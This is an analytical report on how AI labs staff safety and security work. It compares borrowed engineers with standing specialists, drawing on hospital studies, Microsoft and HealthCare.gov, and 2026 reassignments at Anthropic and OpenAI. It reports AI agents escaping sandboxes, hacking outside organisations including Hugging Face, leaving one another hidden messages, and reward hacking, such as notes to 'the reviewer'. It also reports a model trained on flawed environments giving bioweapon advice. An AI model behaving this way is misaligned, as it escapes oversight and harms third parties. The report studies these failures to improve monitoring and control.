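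British hospitals later gave up these emergency arrangements, but they did not recover all their old expertise. *National survey evaluating the introduction of new and alternative staffing models* found that units had returned to the national standard of one nurse for every one or two patients. However, the number of nurses with a critical care qualification per patient had fallen in 18.4 percent of units and risen in only 10.6 percent. Staff turnover had worsened, and units were using more staff who were not registered nurses. The survey can't show how much of this was due to redeployment, and years of exhausting work during the pandemic probably contributed too. A lab that counts only the number of staff after a crisis could miss a similar loss, because replacing two experienced evaluators with two new engineers keeps the team the same size but leaves it with much less knowledge.

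### Heart surgeons who work at several hospitals

Borrowed staff at least know their own organisation. Heart surgery in Pennsylvania offers a good way to measure how much that knowledge helps, because most of the surgeons were contractors rather than hospital employees. In a typical quarter in the mid-1990s, about 30 percent of them operated at more than one hospital, while the nurses, anaesthesiologists and technicians usually belonged to just one. A researcher could therefore compare the same surgeon's results with different teams at about the same time, so the surgeon's general experience would explain little of the difference.

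*The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) found that surgeons' results at a hospital improved with recent practice there, but not significantly with practice elsewhere. An earlier version, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), analysed more than 38,000 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995, adjusting for how ill the patients were and for the past death rates of each surgeon and hospital.

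The predicted death rate for an average patient was 1.8 percent. It was about 0.34 percentage points lower, or nearly a fifth, if the surgeon had done 18 more operations at the same hospital in the previous quarter. Ten more operations at other hospitals made a difference of 0.01 points. Each operation at the same hospital appeared to make about sixteen times as much difference as one elsewhere, though this ratio is rough because the estimate for other hospitals is imprecise. If the two kinds of practice were equally useful, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

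A busy surgeon may get better results partly because she brings in a lot of money, so a hospital that wants to keep her might meet her demand for the best anaesthesiologist. Huckman and Pisano tested this by including each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations in their analysis. The benefit of practice at that hospital shrank by about a fifth but remained. However, the evidence that it differed from the benefit of practice elsewhere became weaker, because a gap as large as the one they now found would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time. A borrowed engineer may have little of this influence with the safety team, however well she knows the lab.

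Surgeons may also choose to operate more often where their patients already do well. The researchers used the previous quarter's operations to reduce this problem, but a surgeon who had always worked well with one team would still appear to have improved with practice. They say they can't distinguish people who learned to work together from people who worked well together from the start. The study therefore does not estimate how long a newcomer needs to become familiar with an organisation.

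Across all the surgeons in Huckman and Pisano's data, operating away from their main hospital had a modest effect on death rates. Huckman and Pisano estimated that moving all these surgeons' patients to the surgeons' main hospitals would save about 12 lives a year in Pennsylvania, where almost 600 bypass patients died annually. Surgeons who split their time between hospitals had slightly higher adjusted death rates than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One surgeon had a death rate of 0.7 percent at his main hospital and 6.8 percent at another, but Huckman and Pisano chose him because the contrast was so stark, and the rates reflect about one death in 143 operations and five in 74.

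### Software teams that have worked together

In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (2009), Huckman, Staats and Upton looked for a similar effect at an Indian software company. They measured familiarity as the average number of times each pair of team members had worked together, and judged each team partly by the number of defects in its software. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (2015) identifies the company as Wipro and the sample as 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees.

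Teams performed significantly better when their members had worked together before. They also did better when members had spent more years in their roles, such as project manager. Years at the company had no consistent relationship with performance.

The main problem is that managers may keep successful teams together and break up bad ones, in which case familiarity would be partly a result of good work. Repeat teams may also get repeat customers, whose projects are easier because the team already understands what they want. The study also covers only one company, whose projects for outside clients may have been more clearly specified than an alignment experiment is.

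The Wipro results suggest that a lab moving twenty engineers to its evaluation team would do better to move a few whole teams whose members have already worked together than to take each engineer from a different product. Engineers from different products would all know the company, but they wouldn't know one another or the evaluators. Moving whole teams might also weaken the effect of Brooks's law, because teammates can help each other.

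*The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* reports that teams with more diverse experience generally performed worse, although familiarity among members helped. Labs investigating an escaped agent will want network engineers, evaluators and alignment researchers to work together, so these staff might benefit from practising as a group beforehand.

### Borrowed insiders and newly hired specialists

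Both studies give a lab reason to doubt that a famous expert will do her best work as soon as she is hired. An evaluator who arrives from another company doesn't know who wrote the sandbox, which test results are unreliable or which manager can stop a launch. Somebody borrowed from elsewhere in the lab may know all of this. Huckman and Pisano warn managers against relying on what they call the "best-athlete" strategy of hiring the most talented people and assuming they will perform equally well anywhere.

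But the Wipro study supports specialists more than that warning suggests. A payments engineer with six years at the lab has no experience in the role, whereas the newly hired evaluator has years in the role but none at the lab. On this evidence, the evaluator's experience should help, but the engineer's may not unless the engineer spent those six years working with the people she is now joining. Neither study directly compares two people like these.

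Someone who has evaluated models for years at the same lab has both advantages. Permanent specialists are therefore hard to replace, since even an equally skilled newcomer has to learn how the lab works. This also suggests that a lab should hire specialists well before it needs them. If there isn't time, it could pair the new evaluator with an engineer who knows its systems and staff.

### How far the hospital evidence applies to AI labs

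SENIC could detect a 32 percent reduction because American patients caught about two million hospital infections a year. Severe AI incidents are much rarer. Suppose a lab without specialists has one a year on average, and specialists prevent 32 percent of them. Researchers would need about 130 years of records from labs with specialists, and another 130 from labs without, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With three labs of each kind, collecting those records would take more than forty years. If labs without specialists averaged one incident every five years, it would take over two centuries.

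Labs could count smaller failures instead, such as an agent reaching a forbidden website. These happen more often, but a lab with good specialists will also notice more of them, just as nurses who look for infections may find more. Ranking labs by reported incidents could therefore reward labs that don't look for them.

The studies also depend on professions in which specialists are clearly defined. A heart surgeon in Pennsylvania had up to seven years of further training after medical school, and patient survival is a clear measure of the surgeon's results. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable standard training, and some of what they learned two years ago no longer applies. Their advantage over a good general engineer may therefore be smaller than an intensivist's advantage over a general physician. But it could be larger for a problem such as a model that recognises when it is being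 tested, because an engineer might not know to look for it.

A lab could measure some of this itself by planting known faults in copies of its test environments and assigning the copies at random to specialists, borrowed engineers working alone, and borrowed engineers who can consult one specialist. It would record how many faults each group found and how long they took. Repeating the exercise with and without AI tools would show whether the tools narrow the gap between the groups. The lab could also use Kerlin and colleagues' design to study night cover, with a specialist on site in some weeks and available by telephone in others.

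The lab would have to invent the faults, so the results would cover only problems its staff had already thought of. To include others, the lab could ask outside specialists to plant some faults without telling the staff what they were.

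## Mass reassignments of engineers at software and AI companies

Several software organisations have moved large numbers of engineers onto urgent security or repair work, and Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2026. These cases resemble the choice a lab faces more closely than sieges or intensive care units do. But most of what we know about them comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish, and nobody can see how the same company would have done without the extra engineers.

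### Microsoft and HealthCare.gov

In 2001, worms (programs that spread between computers on their own) infected hundreds of thousands of machines running Microsoft software. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with a new feature. The next month the Windows division stopped most development, and thousands of its staff took security classes and then spent about two months looking for flaws in their own code. A small permanent team of security specialists designed the classes and set the tasks.

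Microsoft's engineers still missed a serious flaw during the security push, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm used it to infect hundreds of thousands of computers. Most of these ran versions of Windows released before the push, but Windows Server 2003, released afterwards, had the same flaw. Microsoft had published a fix about four weeks before the worm appeared, so the worm also spread because customers hadn't installed it.

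In 2004, after the engineers had gone back to writing features, Microsoft made much of this work compulsory for its main products. Under its Security Development Lifecycle, product teams have to consider possible attacks while designing a program, and permanent security specialists review it before release.

Microsoft began another big effort, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, after Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials. It has given the initiative's size in full-time equivalents, which are hard to interpret because a thousand engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on security count the same as a hundred who work on it full time, though the hundred will probably learn more. The company also gave its engineering divisions their own deputy security chiefs and made security part of every employee's performance review.

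In April 2025, seventeen months after the launch, Microsoft reported that five of the initiative's 28 objectives were nearly complete. Three months later, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into organisations that ran it on their own servers. Microsoft's first fix, released earlier that month, was incomplete.

The rescue of HealthCare.gov needed far fewer people. The US government opened this website for buying health insurance on 1 October 2013, and only six people enrolled on the first day. The White House put Jeffrey Zients, a former budget official, in charge of repairs, and he promised the site would work for most users by the end of November. A small group of engineers from Google and other technology companies joined the contractors who had built it. One of their first jobs was to set up monitoring, because nobody could see which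 part of the site was failing.

On 1 December the government announced that it had met the target, which covered only what customers could see. The system for paying insurers was still unfinished. The engineers already knew how to keep large websites running, so they were more like the sewer diggers who tunnelled under the German lines than the infantrymen at Badajoz. In August 2014 the government founded a permanent team, the US Digital Service, and chose one of the engineers, Mikey Dickerson, to run it.

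### Anthropic's reassignment in April 2026

Anthropic moved its engineers in the spring, before it disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into other organisations' computers, although some press reports imply that the break-ins prompted the move. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in early April the security team decided the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls and monitoring could not handle. The company was also adding infrastructure too quickly for a security team of fixed capacity to keep up.

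The security team directed the effort, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Anthropic's product teams paused most new features, which probably mattered a lot because it freed engineers from much of their usual work. Wellington's infantry volunteers, by contrast, never had time to practise siege work because their commanders wouldn't release them from ordinary duties.

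Much of the work suited people without a security background. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with permanent access to customer data or to the systems that hold its models. It blocked unapproved outgoing traffic from its computing clusters and required internal services to authenticate to one another. It also retired old configurations and shared services. This work is easy to divide, as is checking many test environments for one known fault.

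Anthropic has not described any training for the engineers it moved, or reported how long they took to become useful. If the 150 product engineers stayed for two and a half months on average, they gave up about 31 years of product work in total. If each needed a month to learn the job, they spent 40 percent of that time learning. A standing team of 31 people would work about the same number of hours in a year and spend far fewer of them learning. But it couldn't have changed as many systems by early summer, and it wouldn't have known each product as well as the people who built it.

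Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria or named who judged whether teams met them, so outsiders can't tell how strict they were. The phrase "each team" suggests that Anthropic moved whole teams, an approach that the study of Wipro's software projects would support.

### What Anthropic's effort missed

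The July incidents happened during tests of hacking ability that an outside organisation was running on its own systems. The organisation had left internet access open by mistake, and Anthropic had told the models they had none. Anthropic admits that its security work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

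Reading a sample of transcripts is a poor way to find rare events. Suppose a model breaks into a real system in three of a lab's transcripts, and the lab checks one transcript in ten, chosen at random. The lab will miss all three break-ins 73 percent of the time, and even if it finds one, the break-in will already be over.

More engineers wouldn't have closed this gap, because the security team had assigned them to Anthropic's own systems. A product engineer who spent May tightening access to customer data had no reason to ask how an outside evaluator had set up its network. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents. That is probably true, but it also means three months of work on internal security did nothing to prevent them.

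Anthropic acted quickly once it knew about the problem. By the end of August it had built a monitor that stops a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and had moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. It now asks outside evaluators to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to tell the model exactly which systems it may attack. Some of these precautions take very little work, and somebody could have written the checklist for evaluators in April if evaluations had been part of their job.

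The effort may have left other gaps too. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story, reports that Cathedral Systems, a security startup, said in late October 2026 that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached workplace chat channels on Slack where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some customers' business contact details and basic account records. None of the improvements Anthropic had listed in August concerned workplace chat, but the list may have been incomplete.

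### The freeze on training environments

Anthropic also stopped a different kind of work in April. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, each with a task and a way to score the result. If the scoring is flawed, the model may learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing such behaviour. For example, the model was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in the code it wrote, even in tasks that didn't mention one.

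By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could check them and remove or fix the flawed ones. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case. The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its thinking.

Anthropic therefore froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. The permanent teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software, while the company asked the people who had built the environments to test and repair them. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before the company used it in training again. The teams flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat.

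This was a good way to divide the work because the builders could probably repair an environment in a few hours, while specialists were more likely to notice that its scoring rewarded cheating. The freeze also removed the builders' usual excuse that they were too busy making new environments to repair existing ones.

However, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training for longer. Real warnings are easy to dismiss when most warnings are false. Suppose the monitors flag 300 environments and only 100 have real flaws. A tired reviewer who dismisses every warning will be right two times out of three, but will leave all 100 flawed environments in use. Because dismissing a real warning can result in a model learning to cheat, while investigating a false one might only waste an afternoon, reviewers should need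 strong evidence before dismissing anything. Anthropic is now tightening its rules for dismissing warnings. It hasn't disclosed whether the reviewers were specialists, so we can't infer from their mistakes how well borrowed engineers would judge such cases.

Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see how they would affect its behavior. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other computers, and it gave advice on making bioweapons when that would raise its score. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The company thinks its investment in checking environments may have prevented worse incidents, and that the flaws it missed may have contributed to the July incidents.

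The experiment is good evidence that someone needs to do this work. It doesn't measure how much the freeze achieved, because all 80 environments were flawed, while an ordinary training run would contain a much smaller share of bad ones.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contains enough dates to reconstruct who noticed what.

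| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no action |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool warned of suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Another alert, after the agents had overloaded an internal system | Responders took the system offline and repaired it, and such tests resumed on 7 July |
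| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A further alert about internal systems | Responders began stopping the tests within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and realised that its agents were probably responsible |

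*Warnings and responses at OpenAI.*

OpenAI was slow to understand what its own agents had done. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment it found out, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The worked example of a lab's costs assumed that a lab without specialists notices a crisis 30 days late. OpenAI had monitoring tools and people on call, but it made the connection 23 days after the June alert and 55 days after its own team first saw something odd. Those early signs were not yet the crisis, and the delay was nine days when counted from the first day of the break-in. Still, if the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June and nobody had restarted it, the agents might never have reached Hugging Face two weeks later.

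OpenAI has not explained why they let the test continue. They may have expected agents taking a hacking test to look suspicious. An alignment researcher might have worried more about the messages the agents were leaving for one another. An internal team had seen the agents' message board in May, but the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about it in early July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

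Two other employees had earlier sent emails warning that nobody was monitoring the newest models closely enough during tests, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. They say executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. If their account is right, people at OpenAI had already seen the danger, and a thousand extra engineers would not have made executives act on the warnings.

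After 20 July, teams from across OpenAI took part in the response and reported regularly to its executives. OpenAI also brought in outside specialists, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check the main findings, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar response, with outside forensic specialists and a new system that alerts someone within minutes on any day of the week.

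OpenAI concluded that recognising such behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves). It is writing rules about which warnings staff must pass on, which teams must join a response and who can stop a test. These rules require few extra people and might have helped in June, when the staff on duty noticed the problem but misjudged it.

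### OpenAI moves a quarter of its production engineers

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also moved engineers to security work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from early September, Brockman said, "we actually took 25% of our production engineers and put them to securing ourselves." Production engineers presumably build and run the systems behind OpenAI's products, which would exclude most researchers. OpenAI hasn't published how many production engineers it has, so we can't tell whether it moved more people than Anthropic did.

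One of Reuters' sources dates the move to August and says Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, ordered it. Two sources say Sottiaux has also taken charge of a wider effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. The company already had a chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. Employees told The New York Times that Stuckey and Brockman made many of the daily security decisions. It isn't clear how the three men now share the work.

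Brockman calls the approach a "proactive incident". Staff treat weak defences as if an attack were already under way, and only critical business operations take priority. He tells other companies to do the same. He thinks attackers can just start using new technology, while defenders first have to persuade their executives and colleagues.

The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked Brockman why OpenAI hadn't done this earlier. Brockman replied that the tests had been running in a sandbox, and that a few months earlier OpenAI's models would have been much less useful for finding weaknesses, so the engineers would have made less progress. That may be true of the search for obscure bugs. But three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, and that employees often modified them without a security check. Engineers could have reviewed those changes in 2025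 without a model's help. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Brockman also described an earlier, smaller reassignment. In early 2026, OpenAI asked some of its best engineers to design the most secure sandbox they could on cloud computers, and they built one. He didn't say whether the July tests used it. If they didn't, the engineers had solved much of the problem, but someone still had to move the risky tests into the sandbox. A short project can easily end with a working product that nobody is assigned to introduce everywhere.

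OpenAI hasn't published any exit criteria or explained how it trained the borrowed engineers. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman admits that the company had underestimated its models' hacking abilities. He advises other companies to run tabletop exercises and practise investigating attacks before they need to. This comes close to recommending a trained reserve, but he doesn't say whether OpenAI drills its own product engineers.

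Brockman said in a Bloomberg podcast that OpenAI's wider response included slowing several training runs and a "very painful" reset of its processes, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He did not estimate how much of the delay came from moving engineers. At about the same time, OpenAI reportedly closed its Preparedness team and divided the work among senior staff elsewhere, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

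### Results at OpenAI so far

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the agents' recorded activity from July. This time the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports both figures.

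The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI's staff already knew what the agents had done before they built the system. And in June, a tool alerted people well before the break-in, but they let the test continue. A fast alert would have helped only if the person who received it had made a better decision.

A real case in September is more convincing. A model in training reached the internet through a faulty network setting. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training was still running. People responded much faster than in July, but OpenAI's training system still had a security gap a month after the company moved a quarter of its production engineers. This also appears to be the incident in which the monitor alerted staff but failed to shut the model down.

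Other problems had little to do with the work of production engineers. In October American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia. Better sandboxes would not have prevented the alleged recording, but stricter limits on what each employee can look up might have made the alleged search harder. Staff had been asking for such limits for years. Five people told Reuters that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories.

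Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces OpenAI's early November announcement of its "next internal security sprint", a short burst of security work. Researchers from Cathedral Systems, which had just said it hacked Anthropic, will join OpenAI's staff in attacking the company's defences. OpenAI also more than quadrupled the rewards it pays outsiders who report critical flaws, with a maximum of $172,000 for exceptional findings.

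A second sprint could be a sensible way to find what the first one missed. It could also mean the company returns to security only when embarrassed, since it announced the sprint after Reuters asked about years of ignored warnings. If the same engineers take part within a few months, they should still remember much of what they learned in August.

Some of OpenAI's changes don't depend on the borrowed engineers staying. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It had also rebuilt its research systems to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it monitored those models in most of the settings where employees used them. Permanent staff will have to maintain these changes, and someone has to be able to refuse when researchers keep asking for exceptions, for example because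 a task needs a file from the internet.

### Who directed the borrowed engineers

| Case | Who directed the work | Who did it | What the work missed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | Permanent security specialists, with the chairman's backing | Most of the Windows division | The flaw that Blaster used | Compulsory security reviews |
| Microsoft, from 2023 | The company's security leaders | Engineers across the company | Flaws in SharePoint | Deputy security chiefs in the engineering divisions |
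| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | An official whom the White House appointed | Contractors and a few outside engineers | The system for paying insurers | The US Digital Service |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Its security team | About 150 product engineers, and some researchers | Evaluations, especially by third parties | Tighter access and network rules |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | A product executive, according to Reuters' sources | A quarter of its production engineers | A faulty network setting in a training system | Safety reviews and wider monitoring |

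*Five large reassignments and rescues. Other work may also have contributed to what remained.*

At Anthropic, specialists decided what the borrowed engineers should do. At OpenAI, a product executive apparently reassigned the engineers, though security staff may well have set their tasks. A product executive can cancel the features his engineers would otherwise be building, while a security chief has to ask for that and may be refused in a month without incidents. But the product executive is also responsible for getting products out on time, so he has a reason to declare the security work finished early. Having a security specialist judge whether the exit criteria have been met would reduce this problem and still leave the executive free to move people.

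Specialists don't always give the right orders either. The Windows engineers had expert teachers and a whole division's code to search, but they still missed the flaw that Blaster exploited. Anthropic's mistake was different, because nobody sent its engineers to look at third-party evaluations. More training might have helped Microsoft's engineers find their bug, but it wouldn't have helped Anthropic's unless somebody had also widened the search.

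A lab could therefore ask a few of the people it borrows to look for what the plan has left out. Ten of Anthropic's 150 engineers could have spent a week in April listing every place where its models ran with reduced safeguards, including on other organisations' computers. This is easier to suggest now that we know where the trouble was, but making the list takes no deep knowledge of alignment. Newcomers might be quite good at it because they haven't yet learned which systems are supposed to be somebody else's responsibility.

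## Standing safety teams at AI labs

Anthropic could put its security team in charge of 150 borrowed engineers in April 2026 because the team already existed. AI labs don't publish how many safety specialists they employ, and outside estimates vary widely depending on who counts as a specialist.

### How many people work on safety

In early 2026 Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the big AI labs for staff figures. They declined, so she had Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, estimate them. According to her column, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The four labs had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most 3.4 percent.

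Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Its definition of safety work covered alignment, security and protecting users' mental health, and even included fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, but the search probably missed employees whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one.

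Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic and another 254 across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The column doesn't give separate figures for those three labs. Glass.ai didn't count Meta's safety staff, and there is no comparable public figure for them.

If Glass.ai's count of 119 is right, the product engineers whom Anthropic moved a few weeks later outnumbered its entire safety staff. Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, Anthropic had only about three safety employees for every two borrowed engineers, and many of those safety employees would have been researchers with no particular knowledge of network security.

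Anthropic's share of safety staff is harder to work out. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months. Those figures imply at least 5,000 employees. Olson's count of 119 safety staff, published in March, would be 2.4 percent of 5,000. But the company had fewer employees then, and has probably hired more safety staff since.

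*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives a narrower estimate that covers only technical safety research. It estimates that Google DeepMind has 30 full-time researchers and OpenAI has 15, out of about 620 in the whole field, including universities and non-profits. These numbers are based largely on the research each group publishes, so they leave out people who spend only part of their week on safety.

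Neither estimate separates evaluation or security from the rest. Nobody has worked out a staffing yardstick for AI labs like the one hospitals had for infection control, and it isn't obvious whether one should depend on the number of employees, models or tests.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has repeatedly set up specialist safety teams and then broken them up. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same week.

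Leike complained that his team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Without computing power, alignment researchers can't do much except write. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research, but by then many of its members had left. Transformer found that only three of the ten contributors to a December 2023 Superalignment announcement, not counting administrators and communications staff, still worked at OpenAI.

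OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for far more capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and that OpenAI's leaders were unlikely to dispute this. He said he left mainly because he wanted more freedom to publish.

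OpenAI formed its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. The team had six or seven members. OpenAI closed it in February 2026 and called this a routine reorganisation. Achiam became the company's chief futurist and had left by August.

Preparedness lasted longest, but changed leaders often. Aleksander Madry moved to other work in 2024, his successor gave up the job in 2025, and that December OpenAI was advertising for a replacement. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company merged its safety and research organisations in July and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. One executive would now run both organisations, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly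 leaving as part of company reorganization*.

*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) summarises an August report by the Financial Times that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI called the change streamlining. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody seemed to have lost a job. Scandinaro had moved to studying AI that improves itself.

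OpenAI then denied that it had disbanded the team. Its spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article.

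The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since both describe separate leaders for separate risks. They differ on whether specialists who work in different groups but share a boss are still a team. OpenAI could settle most of this difference by publishing how many people work on preparedness, who decides what they test, and whether they can delay a launch.

Whichever account is right, Scandinaro ran Preparedness for only about five months. A lab that reorganises its specialists every year or so still pays for a permanent team but loses some of the experience and familiarity that helped Wipro's teams.

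### One team or several

A single team can notice risks that only appear when someone combines results from different tests. Suppose the cyber group finds that a model escapes from a weak sandbox in 5 percent of attempts, and the self-improvement group finds that the same model could retrain itself if it ever reached the lab's code. Each group might decide its own result is tolerable. Someone who read both results would see that the model could escape and then make itself more capable.

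A single team also makes it clear who is responsible. The Next Web argues that under OpenAI's old structure, regulators, reporters and staff could point to a named team if the company misjudged a risk, but people inside the teams that build the product now make those judgments.

The same article argues for splitting the work across teams. A central team may file warnings that no one acts on, and the people who write its assessments may not know the models best. Different risks also require different knowledge. A microbiologist who designs tests on pathogens has little to teach someone looking for flaws in network software, and each may learn more from the engineers nearby.

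In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached the company's critical threshold. If Preparedness had closed in July, OpenAI could evidently still hold back a model without it. But this case was easy in one respect, because the ability fell entirely within the cyber specialists' area. It doesn't show whether the new arrangement would catch a danger that fell between two groups' areas.

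OpenAI could cover that gap without rebuilding a large central team. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could assign two or three people to read every group's results and look for combinations. They would need enough time, the right to demand further tests, and a way to bypass the executive who runs both research and safety, because that person has to meet research deadlines.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

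Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", defending much the same arrangement that OpenAI's critics object to. Anthropic also has specialist groups, including alignment researchers, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and the security team that ran the April reassignment.

Anthropic gives one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making sure the company follows its own policy on severe risks. In October 2024 it appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer, to the role. Staff know whom to go to, and a co-founder is harder to ignore than a middle manager. But someone who leads the company's research may find it hard to judge when that research should stop.

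Anthropic has lost senior specialists too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a letter of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't say which decisions he meant, so the letter is weak evidence about how Anthropic treats any particular warning.

Google DeepMind has a central research team called AGI Safety and Alignment. In August 2024 the team's leaders described two branches, one working on alignment and the other on testing models for dangerous abilities. The company also has an AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg was leading in 2025, that makes recommendations on the risks of very capable AI. A separate council of senior staff reviews projects against the company's principles. Both councils draw on people with other full-time jobs, which brings in influential managers but limits how closely the councils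 can examine any one model.

Fewer people have left Google DeepMind with public complaints about safety than have left OpenAI. That could be because its managers listen to their specialists, because the specialists complain privately, or because Google discloses less. Without records of which warnings delayed a launch at each lab, outsiders can't tell which arrangement works better.

### The October 2026 dismissals

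Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they studied the break-in.

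Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property.

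Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She had needed access to the inbox for her work, and says she couldn't get the IT department to remove that access afterwards. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers say that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told an executive. They also say that board members and senior executives knew about their contacts with outsiders, and that they weren't the source of a press article about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor.

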